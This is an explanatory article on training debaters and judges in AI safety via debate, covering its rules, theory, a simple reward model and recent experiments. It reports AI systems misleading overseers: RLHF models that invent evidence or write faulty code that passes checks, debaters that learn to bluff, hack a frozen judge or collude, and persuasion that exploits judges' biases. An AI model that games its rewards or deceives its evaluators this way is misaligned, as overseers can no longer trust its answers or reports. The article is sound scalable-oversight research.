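# Training the judge and the debaters in AI safety via debate

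## The debate game and what each part has to learn

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot reliably check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge, who is usually less capable than they are. The judge's verdict is the reward the debaters learn from. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when dialogue systems were still far below human level. In their proposal the judge is a person, though a model may stand in to save time. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided.

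### The problem with training on approval

The usual way to teach a language model what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In RLHF, people rate a sample of the system's outputs. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these ratings, and adjust the system until its outputs get higher predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities: what the developers want (a program that works, say), the rating a busy person gives, and the reward model's prediction of that rating. Training raises the prediction, and the other two rise only as far as they agree with it.

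When a grader's scores differ from the true quality of the work, a system can raise its reward by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. Wen and colleagues looked for it under ordinary conditions, without rigged rewards or prompts that asked for deception. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid people to check the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After RLHF, the checkers approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the reading answers and 14 points more of the programs, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that checkers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The reading model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and the programming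 model wrote faulty programs that still passed the tests the checkers wrote.

Both models had 7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, and the checkers had little time, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems. However, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found an effect in the same direction. On a set of marketplace questions, RLHF raised the share of top ratings above 80% but also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims.

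More time would have helped Wen's checkers, but it helps less when someone lacks the expertise. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists missing knowledge, along with bias and limited mental capacity, as reasons why people give wrong answers to direct questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about AI systems that do research. Some research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors in judging them. Training AI systems on human approval for these tasks concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

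Irving and colleagues motivate debate by considering progressively harder tasks. In the easiest case, a person can do the task and the system can imitate them. In a harder case, a person can't do the task but can recognise success, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. In a still harder case, the system's answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. One could train a system to point out these flaws, but some of the flaws it alleges may not be real, and then somebody has to point that out too. Continuing this process produces an argument between two parties, with a person listening.

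### The rules

The simplest version of the game has five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning.

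The judge also needs an instruction in plain language. Irving and colleagues suggest giving the win to whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". But the reward comes from the verdict alone, because debate is meant for questions where nobody has the correct answer, which researchers call the ground truth. Experimenters choose test questions with known answers so they can check the verdicts afterwards.

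The rules do not require either debater to lie. Both may defend the same answer, although many experiments assign one debater the wrong answer to see whether it can win. In competitive debates between people, a speaker is penalized for leaving an opponent's point unanswered, but here a debater can win by exposing a single false argument and ignoring the rest. Some judges will find this unfair, and Irving and colleagues expect that judges may need explicit instruction on it.

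In recent work, the two debaters often have different roles. The generator proposes an answer, and the critic argues that it is wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind Gemini model this way on competition-style mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) Their judge votes eight times on each debate. The generator's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight give the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards add up to one instead of zero, but the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game.

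### Alaska or Bali

In the standard example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer a question about where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, which is hard to assess on its own because there might be somewhere better. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge would probably side with him. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob counters that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice doesn't expect another reply to change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

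The debate ends when a debater gives up rather than when the judge feels sure, because the judge can feel sure too early. The judge could have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening because they had forgotten about the passport. After Alice's objection, they could then have felt sure of Alaska because they had never heard of expedited service.

The debate left out many points, such as Bali's nicer beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. The 2019 essay describes another branch, in which Alice's side objects that Bali is too hot, learns that the judge prefers heat to cold, argues that Alaska is mild in summer, and is told that it is January. The possible debates form a tree, and the full reason for preferring Bali is the whole tree, which is far too big to show to anyone. A single debate follows only one path through it, but that path can still be evidence about the rest, because Alice wanted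 to win and chose the objection she thought strongest. If that objection fails, her weaker ones would presumably have failed too.

The rules penalize a change of mind for the same reason. If Alice responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she loses, even though Hawaii may well be the better vacation, because Bali was enough to defeat her original answer. This would be perverse in a conversation between people, who learn from one another as they talk. But Irving and colleagues have in mind debaters at the end of training, who should have thought of Hawaii before giving their first answer. The inference from one path to the whole tree depends on that kind of skill, because when the debaters are poor, a lost argument shows only that nobody thought of the right reply.

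Debate can shorten long chains of reasoning in a similar way. For example, Alice might state how many primes there are below some very large number. She also states the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and so on down to a single number. For a range of a billion numbers this takes about thirty rounds, and the judge only has to add and subtract counts and test that one number for primality.

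Counting suits this treatment unusually well because the parts of a count add up. Evidence about a medical diagnosis or a research finding often combines in more complicated ways, and Irving and colleagues say it is unclear whether zooming in on one consideration gives the right result in such cases. Eight years later, Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, still see no good solution for pieces of evidence that depend on one another, so they doubt that existing debate protocols are sufficient.

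### An analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. To use its results, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm *H*, whose running time grows only polynomially with the input length *n* (like *n*² or *n*³ rather than 2ⁿ).

If *H* answers the question *q* itself, it can handle the problems in the class P. If a powerful system proposes an answer *x* and *H* only checks it, they can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify even if they are hard to find. If an opponent, Bob, can reply, Alice must find an *x* that holds up against every possible reply *y*, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further round adds another ∃ or ∀. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can handle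 PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is an example.

The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in the debate game gives the right answer. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a move, and that the judge, though limited, never errs. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider it still unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power, as all real systems do.

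### The two assumptions

When the players are people and trained models rather than perfect players, the proposal rests on the empirical claim that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two people see a photograph and a third, the judge, does not. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Each may reveal only one pixel. Alice says that one spot is the cat's green eye. Bob can't concede that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass, and Alice answers that grass would continue above or below the spot. Bob has to keep telling new lies to fit the surrounding facts, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult. That is encouraging, but a photograph is an easy case because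 any dispute about it can be reduced to something the judge can look at.

If the claim holds, honesty may be the debaters' best policy at a Nash equilibrium, a state of the game in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The claim could fail in two ways. An argument may have a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power available. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and Buhl and colleagues list the absence of such arguments among the assumptions a safety argument based on debate would need. Or a debater may find and explain the flaw but fail to convince the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) argue that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, so how hard it is to lie depends on the judge. In their test with 369 people, rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts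 by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right.

The training plan also assumes that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. In Go, an amateur who couldn't find any of the moves can still count the score and see which professional won. If debates are like that, a person can supervise systems that argue far better than they do, and a model trained to predict the person's verdicts can be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. If judging a hard debate takes as much understanding as winning it, there is no reason to use the method, because anyone who could judge the debate could have checked the answer.

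### What the debaters and the judge learn

A debater has to find an answer that will survive attack, find arguments for it, order them so that they lead to something the judge can check, and spot the weakest step in the opponent's argument. Choosing an opening answer also takes foresight, because its strength depends on how the opponent can reply. The judge has the narrower task of deciding, from the transcript alone, whose claims held up. The judge may have to check whether a conclusion follows from agreed premises without knowing what many of the terms mean, and must not be swayed by a fluent argument once the opponent has shown it to be false.

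*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives some idea of what these requirements mean for current models. The study paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles, without any training. In three of the five pairings, a critic improved the judge's verdicts. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at the task, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five pairings is a small sample, and the paper presents the pattern as a hypothesis.

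Debaters usually learn through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself or its earlier versions. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Self-play keeps the opponent at about the right strength, since both sides start as beginners and improve together. Kenton and colleagues use one model as both generator and critic, with different prompts, and train it on its games in both roles together. However, self-play is not guaranteed to settle on a stable strategy. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to refute lies because they never encounter any, and then lose to whichever debater starts lying again.

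The judge may learn too, or it may be frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the debaters train. Kenton and colleagues use a frozen judge. Irving and colleagues also used one in their only machine-learning experiment, a small game with images of handwritten digits. They objected to training the judge together with the debaters because that would require correct answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. But training does not correct a frozen judge's mistakes, so a debater that discovers one can keep collecting reward from it. An opponent may stop this by pointing out the mistake, or may find another one to exploit. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to hack the judge unless the designers restrict what the debaters can do.

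After training, the system can answer questions without an opponent or a judge. It can stop after the second rule, once it has stated its answer, although it could still simulate a debate privately to improve that answer. The user relies on the system having learned in training to open with answers that would win a debate. If the judge regularly rewarded a certain kind of wrong answer during training, the system will have learned to give it, and no opponent will be there to point out the error.

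## Why debate needs both strong debaters and a sound judge

How well debate rewards correct answers depends on how well the critic finds flaws and how well the judge recognises them. A small mathematical model can express this dependence exactly. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and none of the studies below uses it.

### A model with three numbers

If the generator's answer is wrong, the critic finds a real flaw in it with probability *f* and otherwise bluffs, alleging a flaw that isn't there. A correct answer has no real flaws, so the critic can only bluff against it. The judge accepts a real flaw with probability *r* and a bluff with probability *s*. The generator earns 1 if the judge dismisses the objection and 0 if the judge accepts it.

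A correct answer faces only bluffs, so its expected reward is 1 − *s*. A wrong answer faces a real flaw with probability *f* and a bluff with probability 1 − *f*, so its expected reward is 1 − *fr* − (1 − *f*)*s*. The difference between them is

(1 − *s*) − [1 − *fr* − (1 − *f*)*s*] = *fr* − *fs* = *f*(*r* − *s*).

Reinforcement learning makes an answer more common when it receives more reward than the alternatives, so this gap pushes the generator towards correct answers.

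| Critic and judge | *f* | *r* | *s* | Reward for a correct answer | Reward for a wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good critic, good judge | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Poor critic, good judge | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Good critic, judge who can't tell flaws from bluffs | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Good critic, judge who prefers bluffs | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.18 |

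The poor critic leaves a small gap in the right direction, which training can still use given enough debates. With a gap of 0.63, it takes about three debates per answer for the difference to reach twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling a difference from chance. With a gap of 0.07, it takes about 190. More debates don't help if the judge can't tell flaws from bluffs, because there is no difference to detect.

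Since the gap is the product of *f* and *r* − *s*, the gain from improving one is proportional to the other. A perfect judge paired with a critic that finds one flaw in ten produces a gap of 0.1, as does a perfect critic paired with a judge whose *r* and *s* differ by 0.1.

When *s* exceeds *r*, wrong answers earn more than correct ones, and a better critic widens the gap. *s* could exceed *r* if the real flaws are technical points that the judge can't follow, while the critic can choose bluffs that sound good. The advantage for wrong answers probably wouldn't last, because a critic rewarded for winning would learn to bluff even when it had found a real flaw. Correct and wrong answers alike would then face only bluffs and earn the same reward, 1 − *s*.

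The model is simplified in that its judge never checks the answer independently, its generator never replies, and its critic can't agree that an answer is right. It also holds the three numbers fixed, but training would change them. A generator can learn to make mistakes that are harder to find, which lowers *f*, and a critic can learn which bluffs fool a particular judge, which raises *s*.

### Expert players in front of a fixed judge

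In their 2018 experiment, Irving and colleagues kept the judge the same and changed who chose its evidence. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images with light strokes on a black background. The judge was a small image-recognition network that saw only a few pixels of each image. They trained one version in advance to name the digit from 6 random nonzero pixels, and another from 4. The first was right 59.4% of the time and the second 48.2%.

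Two players who could see the whole image then took over choosing the pixels. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both declared their digit at the start, then took turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose the ones most likely to mislead. At the end, the player whose digit got the higher score from the judge won.

The players chose each move with a search that tried 10,000 continuations against the judge, rather than with trained networks, so the results approximate debates between almost perfectly skilled players. For each image, the researchers tested all nine possible lies, averaging three runs of each to reduce noise, and counted a win for the liar if any lie worked. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with 6 pixels and 85.2% with 4. With 6 pixels, it won slightly more often when it moved second (90.4%)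 than when it moved first (87.4%).

The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% overstates what the players' choice of pixels contributed, because the judge picked among ten digits in the random test and between two in the debates. In a second version of the game, the judge picks among all ten digits, the liar doesn't commit to one, and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. The honest player won 74.4% of the time with 6 pixels and 59.7% with 4, which is still better than random pixels but by much less. Without a commitment, the liar can steer the judge towards a 3 or an 8 depending on how the game goes. When the liar has to declare a digit beforehand, the honest player has only one claim to refute. Irving and colleagues connect this to their theoretical reason for expecting short debates to work.

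In the debates, the lies that still succeeded clustered on 8 and 9, whereas the judge's mistakes with random pixels were scattered over many digits. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules let players reveal only nonzero pixels. To show that a digit isn't an 8, the honest player needs to reveal a black (zero) pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. The honest player could see these pixels but wasn't allowed to reveal them.

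### More persuasive debaters

By 2024, language models could argue in prose well enough for researchers to vary the debaters' skill. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did this with QuALITY, a reading test. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the judge could not. Each debater had to defend one of two answers to a question about the story over three rounds. Software checked their quotes against the story, and the judge had instructions to trust only quotes that matched.

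To get stronger debaters without training them, the researchers had a model write up to 32 versions of an argument and used another model to pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. Sometimes a model also criticised and revised the argument. This produced twenty debaters from four language models. The debaters competed in a tournament and received Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A debater with a 400-point lead should win about ten debates out of eleven.

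Debaters won more often when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When two copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was more accurate if the model had a higher rating. With strong debaters, the best model judge reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% when it saw only the question and about 92% when it could read the story.

Consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and nobody replies, showed the opposite trend. The judge's accuracy was only 54%, and it fell as the consultants became more persuasive. However, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk published by FAR.AI, points out a problem with this comparison: the judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Since the consultant had the wrong answer half the time, a judge that trusting can't do much better than chance, so the result partly measures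 the judge's gullibility. The speaker's group later trained a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy, and debate was still the only format in which more skilled advocates made the judge significantly more accurate.

Khan and colleagues also varied the judge while leaving the debates unchanged. GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo at every level of debater skill. Its verdicts also gave the debaters a wider range of ratings, as one would expect from a judge that is better at telling good arguments from bad. GPT-4-Turbo maintained its accuracy as the number of rounds rose to six, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became markedly less accurate after two. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 transcripts of debates between people, with the correct answers attached, made it as accurate as Claude 2.1. Fine-tuning it to copy the human judges' written reasoning made it worse.

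Human judges were 88% accurate, better than any of the models. Khan and colleagues read the debates that people had judged wrongly and found that the most common cause was a weak case from the debater with the correct answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. With these judges, better debating would probably have helped more than better judging.

The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the quotations. It dropped when the researchers removed the quotation tool and left only the arguments. When they removed the arguments and left only the quotes, accuracy rose well above that of the normal format, so the debaters' arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it.

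### Judges who can see the whole question

Debate is mainly meant for judges who reason less well than the debaters, though hiding a story from the judge is a convenient way to make the judge weaker. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls a debate information-asymmetric when the debaters have a text that the judge can't see, and capability-asymmetric when they reason better than the judge. An honest debater can win an information-asymmetric debate by finding the right passage. In a capability-asymmetric debate, the judge already has all the information the debaters have and needs help understanding it.

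*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, using 128 questions from each. In three sets, the debaters could read an article containing the answer, but the judge couldn't. In the other six, which covered subjects like mathematics, logic and science and included one set with images, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models, the weakest being Gemma 7B.

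When the article was hidden, debate made every judge more accurate than answering alone, except Gemma 7B, which did not improve. Every judge was more accurate still when it could read the article, so even a weak model benefited more from the source than from a debate between two stronger models.

Debate had almost no benefit when nothing was hidden from the judge. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than alone, while the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been chance. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to use the arguments and that Gemini 1.5 Pro could gain nothing from debaters that were copies of itself. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models far better for answering questions than for judging debates, and they propose training models to judge. Debate did beat consultancy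 on all the tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat because half the consultants were told to defend a wrong answer.

In a fairer version, the stronger model argued for whichever answer it thought correct. It was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. A lone consultant convinced the judge about as easily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at noticing wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

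On the questions with a hidden article, this made the judge less accurate overall with debate than with consultancy. But accuracy is a misleading measure here, because training depends on how differently the judge treats right and wrong answers, and debate did better on that measure. A judge who approved everything the stronger model proposed would be right on 88% of those questions while giving the model the same reward for wrong answers as for correct ones. In the three-number model, that judge's gap would be zero.

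Stronger debaters helped less than in the earlier study. Across five debaters of different strength, the judge tended to be more accurate with higher-rated debaters on the hidden-article questions, but its accuracy differed little on the rest. Adding rounds made no significant difference. The debater with the correct answer still had an advantage at every level of skill. These results come from models that are now more than two years old and that Kenton and colleagues did not train to debate.

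### Debate as a way of labelling rewards

Elasky and colleagues return to the case where nothing is hidden, but with much stronger models. They test whether a weak judge can correctly label a stronger model's answer as right or wrong, which is closer to training because that label would become the reward in RLAIF. They use 976 competitive-programming problems, with answers checked by hidden tests, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where an answer has to match a hidden grid exactly.

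In their design, nobody has to defend an assigned answer, a requirement that weakened consultancy in the earlier experiments. The generator writes a solution and argues for it, and the critic then says whether it agrees. The baseline is the same generator arguing alone. In both formats the judge sees the problem and the proposed solution.

The researchers score the judge's labels with macro-F1. For wrong answers, F1 combines the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong with the share of wrong answers the judge caught. They work out the same score for correct answers and average the two. Unlike plain accuracy, this doesn't reward a judge for giving the same label every time. On this measure, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points out of 100 in the three pairings where the critic helped, and made no significant difference in the other two.

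The table shows the changes that come closest to the gap in the three-number model. It compares a judge who sees only the answer with one who also sees the critic's opening statement. The first two columns of figures show changes in percentage points. The last column shows how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising others' claims.

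| Debaters → judge | Task | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +1.8 | −35.0 | 94% → 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +12.3 | −20.5 | 78% → 100% |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Logic | +33.3 | +8.5 | 98% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.9 | +4.5 | 67% → 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | +3.4 | −0.6 | 61% → 25% |

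In the first three pairings, the critic widened the gap between how often the judge accepted correct answers and how often it accepted wrong ones by 25 to 37 points. In the last two, the gap barely changed. How the critic helped depended on the judge. The Qwen judge had accepted too many wrong solutions, and the critic gave it reasons to reject them. The Opus 4.5 judge had rejected correct solutions to puzzles it mostly couldn't solve itself, and the critic mainly persuaded it to accept them.

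In all five pairings, the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60 to 74% of the problems but correctly judged 76 to 91% of the proposed answers. This doesn't explain why debate failed in two of the pairings, but the critic's advantage over the judge might. In those two, the critic was slightly worse than the gpt-oss judge at classifying answers and less than one point better than the smallest Qwen judge. These judges also checked less once they heard a critic, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the critic's lack of advantage or the judge's reduced checking mattered more.

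Elasky and colleagues then kept the finished debates between Qwen3.5-122B models but replaced the smaller judge with another copy of the 122B model. The score for consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score for debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's advantage therefore fell from 14 points to about 3. The stronger judge could find many of the flaws itself, so the critic helped it less. The three-number model doesn't capture this because its judge depends entirely on the critic.

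The wording of the judge's instructions also affected the results. The original prompt told the judge to be suspicious of the generator's defence and construct its own check. With the smaller Qwen judge, removing these instructions raised the consultancy score and cut debate's advantage to about 7 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. On gpt-oss, the same change lowered scores in every format, partly because the judge more often produced verdicts that the software couldn't read.

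Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, leaving out the later speeches changed 1 to 6% of verdicts and had no measurable effect on the overall score. Giving the judge a second, independent consultant didn't help in the two programming pairings where the researchers tried it, and with the smallest judge it did harm. An outside check of the answer helped the judge more than further advocacy for an answer. One critique may be enough, at least for labelling answers, but this experiment can't show whether longer exchanges would help debaters learn.

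Counts of a judge's errors can also be misleading if the tasks are faulty. In earlier tests on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges appeared to accept wrong programs 90% of the time after a debate, against 30% when they saw only an opening answer. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to faulty tasks and found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140. One task described a date range as including both endpoints, which makes ten days from 1 to 10 January, but its test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge agreed, so the test marked them all wrong.

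The main results are more informative about finding and recognising flaws than about resisting bluffs. The critics in this study could agree with the generator and were not trained to win. When they made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers and seldom invented objections. In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge had in effect adopted the critic's opinion. That works well with a sincere critic, but it is no longer safe if the critic earns a reward every time it defeats the generator. The judge then has to rely more on its own assessment.

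### Is a better debater just a better persuader?

Debaters are trained to win, and some of the skills that win debates may have nothing to do with being right. In the three-number model, greater eloquence could raise both the judge's acceptance of real flaws, *r*, and its acceptance of bluffs, *s*. The gap between them stays the same if both rise equally, but if *s* rises more, debaters who get better at winning will make the verdicts worse.

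The tournament by Khan and colleagues is a fairly direct test of this, because every debater argued for both correct and wrong answers. Choosing arguments for their appeal to the judge helped the correct side more. If it had only made debaters more persuasive, it should have helped both sides equally. In consultancy, similar methods helped the wrong side more. The main difference was that debaters faced an opponent, which suggests that the opponent made the pressure to persuade favor the correct answer. Khan and colleagues offer a further explanation for the consultancy result, which is that RLHF had left the models better at defending correct answers than wrong ones, so they had more room to improve at deception.

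The same study also shows that arguments can persuade judges for reasons other than truth. When debaters wrote arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, the judge rated the longer ones higher because of their length. The researchers had to impose a strict word limit to stop this from distorting their results. Some judges also believed quotations that the tool had marked as unverified.

Kenton and colleagues found less support for the idea that greater skill helps most when a debater is defending the correct answer. Defending the correct answer was always an advantage, but the advantage didn't grow consistently with the debaters' ratings. Choosing the best of four arguments appeared to make a debater win more without making the judge significantly more accurate, roughly as one would expect if the extra skill were mostly persuasive. Both studies may also make debate look more effective than it is,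 because they used models already trained with RLHF to be honest. Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and a debater without that inclination would be harder to beat.

The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* answered this objection by saying that the method has to rely on the other debater to expose lies and manipulation. The judge could also refuse to believe anyone who breaks agreed rules of fair argument, with the opponent helping to enforce them. This answer is reasonable, but it works only if the opponent spots the trick and the judge cares once somebody has pointed it out. Liu and colleagues' experiment with rhetorical tricks suggests that the judge can fail here.

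The MNIST players put the most pressure on their judge, since they could test every move against it before playing, and the honest player still won most of the time. But they could only show the judge real pixels, while a language model can also make things up. None of these language-model results shows what happens when a model learns from many verdicts which made-up claims succeed. The 2026 Google DeepMind study used that kind of training with a frozen judge.

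## How debaters are trained to argue

The procedure that Kenton and colleagues used on competition mathematics in 2026 shows, step by step, how a judge's verdict changes the debaters' weights.

### One training step

1. The program picks a set of questions.
2. The model, with the generator's instructions, reasons in private and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
3. The same model, with the critic's instructions, reads the question and the visible solution, reasons in private and writes a critique. In some runs the generator then writes a rebuttal.
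4. The judge reads the question and the visible turns, and votes on whether the final answer is correct.
5. The votes become the rewards, *r* for the generator and 1 − *r* for the critic. The program deducts a penalty if a critique or rebuttal is too long, and replaces the whole reward with −1 if the private reasoning is in the wrong format.
6. The program updates the weights, and the next debates come from the changed model.

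Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

A debate has several turns but only one verdict. To work out which turn deserves the credit, the program picks one turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed, and has the model write several versions of that turn. Suppose the model writes four critiques of the same solution, and they receive rewards of 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 1. Apart from chance in the judge's votes, the differences must come from the critiques. The average is 0.5, so an update would make the last critique more likely and the first and third less likely, and leave the second unchanged. About half of each batch trains the model as generator, and the other half trains it as critic.

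Their exact algorithm is proprietary, but the textbook version moves the weights in the direction

(*R* − *b*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*),

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes the text *y* after reading *x*, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. *R* is the reward, and *b* is a baseline such as the average of 0.5 in the example.

### What the rules reward

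Kenton's generator chooses its own answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) instead assigned each debater a side to defend, and one of the two sides was always wrong. A debater with an assigned side can learn how to present a case but not which answer to give, because it never chooses one. It also spends half its practice making wrong answers convincing. Irving and colleagues preferred to let debaters choose their answers so that none would be rewarded specifically for fooling the judge.

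If two symmetric debaters can freely choose their answers and both know the right one, both will give it and have little left to argue about. Splitting the roles into generator and critic guarantees a disagreement, but the critic then has to attack correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for the critic. One told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, and the other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic's reward was 1 − *r* in both cases, so a critic that followed the honest instructions and confirmed a correct solution would usually lose. In a post about the study, they accept that the critic may lie, because after training they keep only the generator's first answer and want it to have faced the strongest attack available.

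Using one set of weights for both roles keeps the debaters about equally strong. Two separate models could specialise, but one might become much stronger and be able to tell lies that the other can't refute. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it produces text. An intentional lie would then be easy to discover, though the opponent would still have to explain it to the judge.

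When a model debates itself, the rewards discourage the two sides from colluding. They add up to one, so the two sides can't both gain by fooling the judge together. But if both sides already shared some aim before training, the model might not care about the reward in the way the designers assume. Kenton and colleagues therefore recommend starting debate training with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude.

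### Choosing the best of N arguments

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by having the model write N arguments and keeping only the best one. This method, called best-of-N sampling, takes less compute than reinforcement learning.

Take a pool of *K* arguments, ranked from 1 for the least convincing to *K* for the most convincing. If one draws *n* of them at random, with replacement, and keeps the best, the argument with rank *k* is chosen with probability

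(*k*/*K*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*K*)ⁿ.

The left-hand term is the chance that no draw ranks above *k*. Subtracting the right-hand term removes the cases where every draw ranks below *k*. In a pool of 50, the most convincing argument has a 2% chance of selection when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. Raising *n* therefore optimizes the debater more strongly for winning.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used this dial in 2026 to imitate self-play between a generator and a critic. If *J*(*a*, *c*) is the judge's probability that answer *a* is correct after reading critique *c*, ideal play by both sides gives

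max over *a* of [min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*)].

The generator looks for the answer that holds up best against the most damaging critique. To approximate this, the researchers sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge scored the results, and the researchers could then vary how strongly either role was optimized without generating anything new. The full set for each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500, so the main experiment had only 28 questions. They covered programming, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The debaters in the main experiment were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was a smaller Qwen model.

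On the programming questions, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval, but fewer of the solutions were correct. Adding a critic stopped this. Using the best of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference on any of the three kinds of task. A rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on the Lean proofs. Selecting the best rebuttals also added little.

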